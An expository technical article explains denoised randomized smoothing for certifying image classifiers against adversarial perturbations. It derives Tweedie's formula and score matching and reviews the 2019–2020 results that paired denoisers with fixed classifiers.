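# Denoising images with score functions for randomized smoothing, and what it costs to estimate the score

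## Why smoothed classification adds noise and then has to remove it

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier's answers provably stable. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. When that label's lead is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the original image could alter the result. The guarantee depends on the noise, but the noise also makes the images hard to recognise. Denoised smoothing, a variant from 2020, therefore uses a denoiser to clean each copy before classifying it.

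For Gaussian noise, the denoiser with the smallest average squared error can be computed from the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. A neural network that approximates the score at many noise levels can replace a separate denoiser for each level. Training such a network on large images takes a lot of computation, and researchers have tried to reduce it by changing the architecture, the training objective and the optimiser.

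### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Such changes do far more damage than random noise. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, distortions of about 0.06 per value reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise roughly sixteen times as strong left the digits barely readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,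 describe adversarial changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

The weakness remains after more than a decade of work on it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard network labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to 8/255.

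Which attacks count as small depends on how we measure the distance between two images, and two measures matter here. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the first change has an ℓ1 size of 1 and the second about 31.

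Defences come in two kinds. The first, an empirical defence, is a classifier that known attacks fail to fool. The best known is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Empirical defences do not guarantee robustness. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, an attack is only a search, so when it fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have missed a better perturbation. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. An accuracy of 0% shows that the classifier is not robust, but a high accuracy may fall under a later attack, as it did for many published defences.

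A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within a stated distance of the image, so it also covers attacks within that distance that haven't been invented yet. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large neural networks. When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper in 2019, exact verification had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

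### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing avoids reasoning about the network's interior. Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise lands on the image:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives its own independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first derived a guarantee for this construction, using inequalities from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible one. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

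R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, it converts 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.99 to about 2.33.

The argument is simplest with two labels, A and B. When an attacker moves the image by a perturbation δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender knows only that a share pA of the original cloud gets label A, so the guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the region labelled A holds as little of the shifted cloud as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, that region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary, and A's share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is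 the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With more labels, the same reasoning limits how fast any other label's probability can rise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof by showing that Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. This value can fall at that rate for the most likely label while it rises at the same rate for the second most likely, so the gap between the two values shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which gives the factor σ/2.

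R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed label changes. For a particular classifier, R can still be much smaller than the distance over which the smoothed label stays the same. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed label never changes anywhere, yet whose certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. Other types of noise give guarantees for other distances, such as ℓ1 for Laplace noise.

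### Certification by sampling

The defender cannot calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it. The procedure from Cohen and colleagues first takes a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and uses the most frequent label as its guess for A. It then draws N fresh copies and counts how many get that label. The second batch has to be new because a label that won the first batch partly by luck would have an inflated count there. From the count k, the defender computes a Clopper–Pearson lower confidence bound L, which exceeds the true pA with probability at most α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) writes L as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution. All other labels together have probability at most 1 − L, and substituting this for pB reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(L). If L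 is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

With N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, roughly 9,930 votes for A give L = 0.99. If σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. There is at most a 0.1% chance that the sampling produces a wrong certificate, meaning one whose label can change within the stated radius.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all N copies agree, the bound is α^(1/N), which is about 0.9993 for the same N and α. The corresponding radius is 3.2σ, so at σ = 0.25 no image can receive a certified radius above about 0.80. Using ten times as many copies raises this limit only to 0.95. A substantially larger radius requires a larger σ.

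The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, and trained each base classifier on images with the matching level of noise. The second column below gives the ceiling for their setting of N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and each column after it gives certified accuracy, in per cent, at the radius in its heading.

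| σ | Highest possible radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros mark radii too large to certify at that noise level. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 makes radii above 1 possible but lowers plain accuracy, shown in the radius 0 column, by 36 percentage points.

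### How much noise that is

The other standard test dataset is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually crop to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 dimensions and a cropped ImageNet image has 150,528. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise usually has a standard deviation of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, so even the middle level is half the full brightness range.

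The typical ℓ2 length of the noise is σ√d. At σ = 0.5, that is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and about 194 on ImageNet. The certified radius in the worked example was 1.16, so the noise moves an image about 24 times that distance on CIFAR-10 and about 167 times that distance on ImageNet.

The mismatch arises because the noise's length comes from all d directions, while its standard deviation along any single direction, including the attacker's, is just σ. The proof involves only the attacker's direction, so d does not appear in the formula for R.

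Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph carry much the same information, and averaging them cancels noise, so a noise length of 194 does not make an ImageNet picture seven times harder to read than a CIFAR-10 picture. Cohen and colleagues note that averaging 2 × 2 blocks halves the noise level, so an image with twice the resolution tolerates twice the σ and can have twice the certified radius. By the same arithmetic, shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 would cut noise of 0.5 to about 0.07.

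The length matters a great deal for a classifier trained only on clean images, because almost none of the noisy copies fall near the original. Clean and noisy images occupy practically separate regions of the space, and ordinary training doesn't prepare the network for the noisy one. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an off-the-shelf ImageNet ResNet-50 with no other change. Its certified accuracy was 4% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.0. The theorem still held, but the votes were too scattered for it to certify much.

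One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did, which requires a new classifier for each noise level. The other is to keep the classifier unchanged and remove the noise from the images.

### Why a denoiser cannot break the certificate

The guarantee that comes from adding noise still holds if a denoiser then removes the noise, because the theorem places no condition on the base classifier f, which can be "any deterministic or random function". A denoiser D followed by a classifier is such a function, so the formula for R applies when the votes counted are those of the pair. The certificate covers only the smoothed pair, and the original classifier on its own is as easy to fool as it was before.

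A bad denoiser can therefore reduce certified accuracy, but it can't invalidate the certificate. If it blurs away the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, the right label gets fewer votes, and the smoothed classifier certifies a smaller radius, abstains or returns the wrong label. In the extreme case, a denoiser that turned every input into the same picture of a cat would make the classifier answer "cat" everywhere. A certificate that this answer never changes would be true, but only the inputs that are actually cats would count toward certified accuracy.

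Older defences that cleaned up their inputs tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, which the defender knows nothing about, and stronger attacks soon broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, so the defender knows its distribution exactly.

A denoiser has to process every noisy copy of the image, however unclear, because discarding copies can invalidate the ordinary certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) separates processing each copy from choosing among the copies. A fixed projection, or even a randomised repair step, treats a noisy copy the same way whether it came from the original image or the attacked one, so the certificate still holds. But if a system discards 90% of the copies as too unclear and one label wins 90% of the rest, that label has the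 support of only 9% of all the copies, and the share that survives the filter can itself change as the image moves. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, putting the survivors' vote shares into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10.

Under that rule, better denoising gives larger certified radii. When Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the same ResNet-50 without retraining it, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%.

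## From Tweedie's formula to score networks, 1956 to 2019

The formula that connects denoising to the score comes from statistical work that was originally unrelated to images. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, Robbins (1956) considered estimation problems that recur many times. For example, an insurer might want to estimate each driver's underlying accident rate but know only how many accidents each driver had last year. If the insurer also knew the prior distribution, which describes how underlying rates vary across all drivers, the best estimate for a driver would be the posterior mean, the average underlying rate among all drivers with the same count. But the prior is usually unknown.

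Robbins showed that the observations themselves can sometimes take its place. If accident counts follow a Poisson distribution, the posterior mean for a driver with x accidents is

(x + 1) × p(x + 1) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of all drivers who had x accidents. Suppose that 200 drivers out of 1,000 had one accident and 50 had two. The estimated rate for a driver with one accident is then 2 × 50/200, or 0.5 a year, and the insurer never had to know the prior. The posterior mean can be far better than the raw count. For one prior with an average rate of 10, Robbins calculated that it has an eleventh of the squared error.

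The last, more general example in the paper covers every distribution of the form e^(λx) f(x) h(λ), where λ is the unknown quantity, and gives the posterior mean of λ as the derivative of log(p(x)/f(x)). Robbins took it from the statistician Maurice Tweedie, citing a 1947 article and adding "I am indebted to him for this example". Robbins called these distributions "Laplacian", which is confusing today because the family includes Gaussian noise but not the Laplace noise used in randomized smoothing. For a clean value μ and noise level σ, setting λ = μ/σ² and f(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) in the general result and multiplying by σ² gives the Gaussian formula.

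Robbins did not write out the Gaussian case. Saremi and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Neural Empirical Bayes*, credit it to Miyasawa, who published it in 1961 in *An empirical Bayes estimator of the mean of a normal population*. Some work on image denoising therefore calls it Miyasawa's result. The more common name is Tweedie's formula, which Efron (2011) used in the title of *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces that name to a personal communication from Tweedie, although Robbins's reference list shows that at least part of the work was already in print.

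### The Gaussian formula, line by line

Let x be a clean image with density p(x), and let y = x + ε be a noisy copy, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I). The density of noisy images at y adds up the contributions of all the clean images that could have led there:

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) φ_σ(y − x) dx,

where φ_σ is the density of the noise. Now differentiate with respect to y. Only the Gaussian factor depends on y, and its gradient is the same Gaussian multiplied by (x − y)/σ², so

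∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) p(x) φ_σ(y − x) dx.

Next, divide both sides by p_σ(y). The left side becomes ∇ log p_σ(y), which is the score. On the right, Bayes' rule says that p(x) φ_σ(y − x) / p_σ(y) is p(x | y), the density of the clean image given the noisy one. Multiplying through by σ² gives

σ² ∇ log p_σ(y) = ∫ (x − y) p(x | y) dx = E[x | y] − y.

The integral of x against p(x | y) is the posterior mean, E[x | y]. The integral of y is just y, because p(x | y) integrates to 1. Moving y to the other side gives Tweedie's formula:

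E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

*Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) includes the same proof in an appendix and calls the result "the core relationship underlying diffusion models". The proof works in any number of dimensions and for any distribution of clean images, but the noise must be Gaussian because the second line uses the gradient of a Gaussian. Other noise types have their own identities.

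The posterior mean matters because no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. Write m for E[x | y] and let a be any other guess at the clean image. Then

E[‖x − a‖² | y] = ‖a − m‖² + E[‖x − m‖² | y].

The cross term vanishes because x − m has mean zero given y. The second term on the right does not depend on a, so the best choice is a = m. Robbins proved this in 1956 by completing the square.

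The clean density p(x) appears in the derivation but not in the result, so minimizing the expected squared error requires knowing only how noisy images are distributed. The posterior mean is unusual in this respect. Efron (2023) points out in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* that most other questions about the clean value, such as how likely it is to exceed 2, require an estimate of the prior.

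The formula moves the noisy image towards places where noisy images are more common, and σ² sets the step size. This looks like one step of gradient ascent, which normally needs many small steps. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) stresses that here a single step gives the optimal estimate of the clean image at any noise level.

### An example with two clean values

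Suppose the clean "image" is a single number, −1 or +1 with equal chance, the noise level is σ = 0.5, and the noisy value is y = 0.3. If the clean value was +1, the noise was −0.7. If it was −1, the noise was 1.3, which is about 11 times less likely. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 0.917 for +1 and 0.083 for −1, and the posterior mean is 0.917 − 0.083, or 0.834. In general, the posterior mean equals tanh(y/σ²), which here is tanh(1.2).

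The score gives the same answer by a different route. The noisy density is a mixture of two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−y²/(2σ²) + log cosh(y/σ²),

and the derivative of that is (tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ². At y = 0.3 the score is (0.834 − 0.3)/0.25, or about 2.13. Tweedie's formula then gives 0.3 + 0.25 × 2.13, which is 0.834 again.

This estimate, the posterior mean, is not a possible clean value, but its average squared error is 0.305, compared with 0.333 for guessing +1. That guess would be right 92% of the time, but its rare mistakes are large. Similarly, when several clean images fit a noisy one, the best squared-error estimate is a blend of them and may look blurred.

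The score also shows how uncertain the estimate is. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) derives a second-order relationship, which in one dimension gives the posterior variance as σ² plus σ⁴ times the derivative of the score. That derivative is about 0.88 here, so the variance is 0.25 + 0.0625 × 0.88 = 0.305, the average squared error above.

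The posterior mean depends heavily on σ. If the same y = 0.3 had come from noise of σ = 0.25, the posterior mean would be 0.9999 and the score about 11.2. At σ = 1, the posterior mean would be 0.291 and the score almost zero, so the formula would barely change y. Each noise level produces a different noisy density and therefore a different score.

### From fitted curves to score matching

In the example, the score had a formula because the clean distribution was known. In practice, one has to estimate the score from data. In 1956, Robbins suggested replacing the true density of the observations with "a smoothed interpolation" of their observed frequencies.

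Efron's 2023 article estimates the score from data in a prostate cancer study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in patients and healthy controls. For each gene, the study recorded a number equal to the true difference plus Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Efron sorts these numbers into 97 bins, fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the log density, and differentiates it to get the score. A gene with a measured value of 4 then has an estimated true difference of 2.56, compared with 0.90 under the older James–Stein rule, which shrinks all the measurements by the same factor. The fitted curve suits these data better because most genes show no real difference and a few show a large one.

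This works because 6,033 points are enough to estimate a curve in one dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and even two bins per dimension would make 2^3072 bins, nearly all of them empty. Kernel density estimates, which sum a small bump placed on every data point, suffer from what *Neural Empirical Bayes* calls "a severe curse of dimensionality". Saremi and Hyvärinen use a neural network to approximate the score instead.

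Training such a network is less straightforward than it sounds. Ordinary regression needs examples of the right answer, and nobody knows the true score at even one image. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, had found a way round this while working on another problem. Many statistical models specify a density only up to a constant factor, and finding the constant means integrating over all possible inputs, which is hopeless for images. The score avoids the constant altogether: taking the logarithm turns the factor into an added term, and differentiating removes it. Hyvärinen therefore proposed to fit a model by making its score s_θ match that of the data, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters:

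minimise ½ E‖s_θ(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖².

The unknown score is still there, but expanding the square isolates it. The term ½‖s_θ(x)‖² needs only the model. The squared score of the data does not depend on θ, so it can't affect which θ is best. That leaves the cross term, −E[s_θ(x) · ∇ log p(x)]. Since p ∇ log p = ∇p, it equals −∫ s_θ(x) · ∇p(x) dx, and integration by parts moves the derivative from p onto s_θ, provided that p(x) s_θ(x) fades to zero far from the data. The objective becomes

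E[ tr(∇s_θ(x)) + ½‖s_θ(x)‖² ],

an average over data points of quantities that one can compute from the model alone. Hyvärinen called it "a surprising result".

The first term takes the most computation. For an image with d pixel values, the score has d components, and ∇s_θ is the d × d table of how each component changes with each pixel value. The trace, tr, is the sum of the table's diagonal entries, which give the change in each component with its own pixel value. Backpropagation, the standard method for differentiating a neural network, produces one row of the table per pass. An exact trace therefore takes 3,072 passes for one CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for one cropped ImageNet image, and training repeats this for every image in every update.

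None of this affected the original paper, which used no neural network. Its three examples were small predefined models whose derivatives can be worked out more explicitly, according to the online notes *Score matching of Aapo Hyvärinen*. In 2010, Kingma and LeCun trained a network for image denoising with the exact objective. Lee (2021) writes in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* that this was possible only because the network was primitive.

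### Regression on the added noise

Pascal Vincent removed the trace term from the score matching objective in 2011, in *A connection between score matching and denoising autoencoders*. A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted copies. Vincent showed that training one with Gaussian noise amounts to score matching on the noisy density p_σ.

The method, denoising score matching, takes a clean image x, adds noise to get y, and uses the gradient of log p(y | x) as the regression target. Here p(y | x) is the density of noisy copies of that one image. It is a Gaussian centred on x, so the target is simply (x − y)/σ², or −ε/σ². Whoever added the noise knows it exactly. The objective is

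minimise ½ E‖s_θ(y) + ε/σ²‖².

It may seem odd that this should work, since the target is the score of a single Gaussian bump and the network is supposed to learn the score of all the bumps together. The proof compares the new objective with the one we would like to minimise, ½ E‖s_θ(y) − ∇ log p_σ(y)‖². Expand both squares. Each contains ½ E‖s_θ(y)‖², and each contains a squared target that does not depend on θ. Only the cross terms remain. For the objective we want, leaving out the minus sign that both share, the cross term is

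E[s_θ(y) · ∇ log p_σ(y)] = ∫ s_θ(y) · ∇p_σ(y) dy.

Now write p_σ(y) as ∫ p(x) p(y | x) dx and take the gradient inside the integral, where ∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x). The result is

∫∫ p(x) p(y | x) s_θ(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) dx dy = E[s_θ(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)],

which is the cross term of Vincent's objective. The two objectives differ by a constant, so the same θ minimises both. Lecture notes from the University of Washington finish their version of the proof by completing the square, adding the squared target at the end because it makes no difference to the minimiser.

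A shorter argument uses Tweedie's formula. A regression with squared error learns the average target for each input. Here the target is (x − y)/σ², and its average given y is (E[x | y] − y)/σ², which is the score by Tweedie's formula. In the two-point example, a training pair with y = 0.3 has a target of 2.8 if the clean value was +1 and −5.2 if it was −1. The score is the average of these targets, weighted by the probability of each clean value given y, which is 0.917 × 2.8 − 0.083 × 5.2 = 2.13.

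The individual targets vary widely around that average, which slows training and keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect network. But training no longer requires the computationally demanding trace, so each example needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels the image has.

Unlike with Hyvärinen's objective, the network learns the score of the noisy images rather than the clean ones. For modeling clean images, this is an approximation that is good only when σ is small. Denoising doesn't need the approximation, because Tweedie's formula uses the score of the noisy images.

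### Why one noise level was not enough

Yang Song and Stefano Ermon's 2019 paper, *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, presents a method for generating images. The method starts from random pixel values and repeatedly takes a small step along the estimated score, adding a little fresh noise each time. If the score is accurate, the values gradually turn into a plausible picture.

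The starting point looks nothing like a picture, so it lies in a region where the density of real images is practically zero. Score matching is unreliable there because both objectives above average the error over images drawn from the data, and a region with almost no data has almost no influence on training. The network's output there can be badly wrong even when the loss is low.

In the two-point example, noisy values in the gap between the two clean values quickly become scarce as σ falls. At σ = 0.5, about 2.2% of noisy values fall between −0.1 and 0.1, which is enough to learn the score in the gap. At σ = 0.1, only about one in 10¹⁹ does, so no training set would contain one, although the true score there is still well defined.

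Large noise fills these gaps. It spreads the training images so widely that even the random starting point resembles some of them, so the network can learn which direction to move from there. But it also blurs the distribution, so a score learned at large σ can't supply fine detail. Song and Ermon therefore trained one network on a range of noise levels, with the level as a second input. Generation starts with the score for the largest noise level and works down to the smallest.

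Their loss adds up denoising score matching at K levels. In the form that Lee gives, it is

(1/K) Σᵢ (σᵢ²/2) E‖s_θ(y; σᵢ) + (y − x)/σᵢ²‖²,

where y is a copy of x with noise of level σᵢ. The weights σᵢ² keep the levels in balance. The target is −ε/σᵢ², and since ε has a typical length of σᵢ√d, the target has a typical length of √d/σᵢ. Its square is 10,000 times as large at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 1, so without weights the smallest noise would dominate training and the network would learn little about the rest. Multiplying by σᵢ² cancels this. If z = ε/σᵢ is the noise rescaled to standard deviation 1, each term becomes ½ E‖σᵢ s_θ(y; σᵢ) + z‖², and z has the same typical size at every level.

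A score network used for randomized smoothing must be trained at large noise levels, even though it doesn't have to generate images. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves an image only a fiftieth as far as noise with σ = 0.5, so a network trained only at σ = 0.01 would learn almost nothing about the inputs that a smoothed classifier has to process at σ = 0.5.

### Noise, clean image and score

Song and Ermon's network outputs a score. Other networks output an estimate of the clean image, and many diffusion models output an estimate of the noise. Given the noisy image y and the noise level σ, any one of these outputs can be converted into the others. Since y = x + ε, the best estimate of the clean image, x̂, and the best estimate of the noise, ε̂, add up to y. Tweedie's formula relates both to the score s.

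| Network output | Clean image | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean image x̂ | x̂ | y − x̂ | (x̂ − y)/σ² |
| noise ε̂ | y − ε̂ | ε̂ | −ε̂/σ² |
| score s | y + σ²s | −σ²s | s |

Every entry involves only adding y and multiplying by a constant. In the two-point example, a network that estimates the noise should output −0.534 at y = 0.3. Subtracting this output from 0.3 gives the clean estimate, 0.834, and dividing the output by −0.25 gives the score, 2.13.

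The choice of output does affect training, because the constants change how much an error counts. An error in the score becomes an error σ² times as large in the clean image, so squared errors differ by a factor of σ⁴. A loss on the clean image therefore gives more weight to large noise levels than an unweighted loss on the score does. Song and Ermon's weights fall between the two. If σ²s_θ is written as minus the estimated noise, their loss becomes plain regression on the rescaled noise z, with the same weight for every level. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which many later image generators build on, uses essentially this loss.

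They had come to it from a different direction. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces that paper back to variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct data, and Song and Ermon's network back to the energy-based models of the 1980s. A third line, flow matching, trains a network to output the velocity at which noise should move to become an image. Lai and colleagues show that all three turn an intractable objective into a tractable regression, much as Vincent did, and that they describe the same evolution from noise to data.

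Many diffusion models also shrink the image while they add noise, so that y = ax + bz for known constants a and b. Dividing by a restores the form used here, with σ = b/a. A diffusion model trained to estimate z therefore also estimates the score at each of its noise levels. The score estimate for the rescaled image y/a is the network's output divided by −σ.

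## A separate network for every noise, 2019 to 2020

Song and Ermon's score network handled many noise levels at once. In randomized smoothing, researchers at that time usually trained a new network for each level, at first the classifier itself and later a denoiser placed in front of a classifier.

### Classifiers trained on noise

For each noise level, Cohen and colleagues trained a base classifier on noisy images, with the same σ that they later used for smoothing. The certificate depends on how often the classifier gives a noisy copy the right label. If q(y) is the probability that the network assigns to the right label for input y, that share is roughly E[q(x + ε)], and Jensen's inequality gives

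log E[q(x + ε)] ≥ E[log q(x + ε)].

The right side is the negative of the ordinary classification loss on noisy images, so minimising that loss raises a lower bound on the log of (approximately) the vote share.

Cohen and colleagues used three noise levels (σ) on ImageNet and four on CIFAR-10 because no single level is best at every radius. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (49%), σ = 0.50 at radius 1.0 (37%) and σ = 1.00 at radius 3.0 (12%). Training one ImageNet classifier took about three days on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

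To test whether one of these classifiers could work at several noise levels, Cohen and colleagues smoothed at σ = 0.50 with classifiers trained at other levels. Certified accuracy fell, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) later proved that the best smoothing level need not equal the training level, and reported better experimental results when the two differed. This gives some freedom in pairing the levels, but it doesn't produce a classifier that works at all of them.

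Using more types of noise requires more classifiers. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that uniform noise certifies ℓ1 distances much better than Gaussian or Laplace noise does, while nothing they tried beat Gaussian noise for ℓ2. A defender using all three types at three levels on ImageNet needs nine classifiers, and training them at three days each would occupy the four graphics cards for 27 days. On CIFAR-10, with four levels, the defender needs twelve classifiers.

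Research comparisons needed many more networks. Yang and colleagues trained models across a range of levels for each noise type and plotted the best certified accuracy at each radius, so each curve combines the results of many networks. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, used the same 15 levels on CIFAR-10. They compared uniform noise with two versions of their "splitting" noise, which cuts the range of pixel values at random points and replaces each value with the middle of its piece. Testing three noise types at 15 levels required 45 classifiers, not counting repeats with other training methods.

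### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Salman and colleagues wanted to leave the classifier unchanged, so they trained only the denoiser. A company that sells image classification may not want to maintain a second, robust model, and its customers can't retrain the model. Lécuyer and colleagues had already put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier, but mainly to speed up training, and they fine-tuned the classifier afterwards.

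They tried two losses. The first is the squared error between the denoised image and the clean one:

E‖D(x + ε) − x‖².

The posterior mean minimises squared error, so a denoiser trained with that loss is already a score network for one noise level, though it outputs a clean image instead of the score itself.

The second, the stability loss, ignores the pixels and looks at the label:

E[ℓ(F(D(x + ε)), f(x))].

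Here f(x) is the label that the fixed classifier gives the clean image, F is the classifier's list of label probabilities, and ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Training sends gradients back through the classifier into the denoiser but updates only the denoiser. It needs no human labels, and using the true labels instead of f(x) made little difference.

The defender needs full ("white-box") access to the classifier to compute those gradients. A customer who can only submit images and read the labels has query ("black-box") access. For that case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser against other classifiers, called surrogates, hoping it would also work with the real one.

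Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ. On CIFAR-10 they used three convolutional networks taken or adapted from the denoising literature: DnCNN, a version of DnCNN with twice as many channels per layer, and MemNet. On ImageNet they used only DnCNN because graphics memory was limited. They did not claim that these were the best available denoisers.

### What the denoiser recovered

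The table gives the best certified accuracy, in per cent, at four ℓ2 radii. The classifier is a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The "trained on noise" rows are Salman and colleagues' figures for the method of Cohen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | denoiser, query access | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
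| ImageNet | denoiser, full access | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| ImageNet | classifier trained on noise | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | denoiser, query access | 45 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | denoiser, full access | 56 | 41 | 19 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | classifier trained on noise | 59 | 45 | 21 | 13 |

On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, the denoiser nearly makes up for not retraining it. It falls further short on ImageNet, where at radius 0.5 it closes 29 points of the 48-percentage-point gap between using no denoiser and using a classifier trained on noisy images. At radius 1.5, it closes only 6 points of a 29-point gap.

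Salman and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image and Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000, but this difference explains little of the gap at radius 0.5. With σ = 0.25, an image needs about 98.2% of the votes to be certified at that radius with 10,000 copies, and 97.9% with 100,000. The comparison figure is also slightly uncertain, since it is 52% in the table but 49% in Cohen and colleagues' own paper.

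Better classifiers gained less from the denoiser. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the shortfall compared with training on noise was 7 points for a ResNet-18, 12 for a ResNet-34 and 19 for a ResNet-50. A conference reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper noticed the trend and worried that the method might not scale. The shortfall also grew with σ. Both patterns would make sense if the denoiser was the bottleneck, because a stronger classifier can't use detail that the denoiser has lost.

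Salman and colleagues also tested the method on commercial classifiers whose internals they could not see, from Microsoft (Azure), Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 ImageNet pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. Certified accuracy rose for all four. But 100 copies at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above about 0.38, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, and the test already required 10,000 queries to each service.

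### Why the stability loss did better, and what it cost

Salman and colleagues found that on ImageNet, denoisers trained on squared error did better after fine-tuning on the stability loss. On CIFAR-10 with full access, training on the stability loss from the start worked even better.

Squared error weights every pixel value equally, so a patch of sky counts as much as an equally large patch of an animal's face. It also favours the posterior mean, which may be blurred, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may mislabel a blurred image. The certificate depends only on the labels the classifier assigns. The stability loss is low when noisy copies get the same label as the clean image, which is very close to what the certificate measures.

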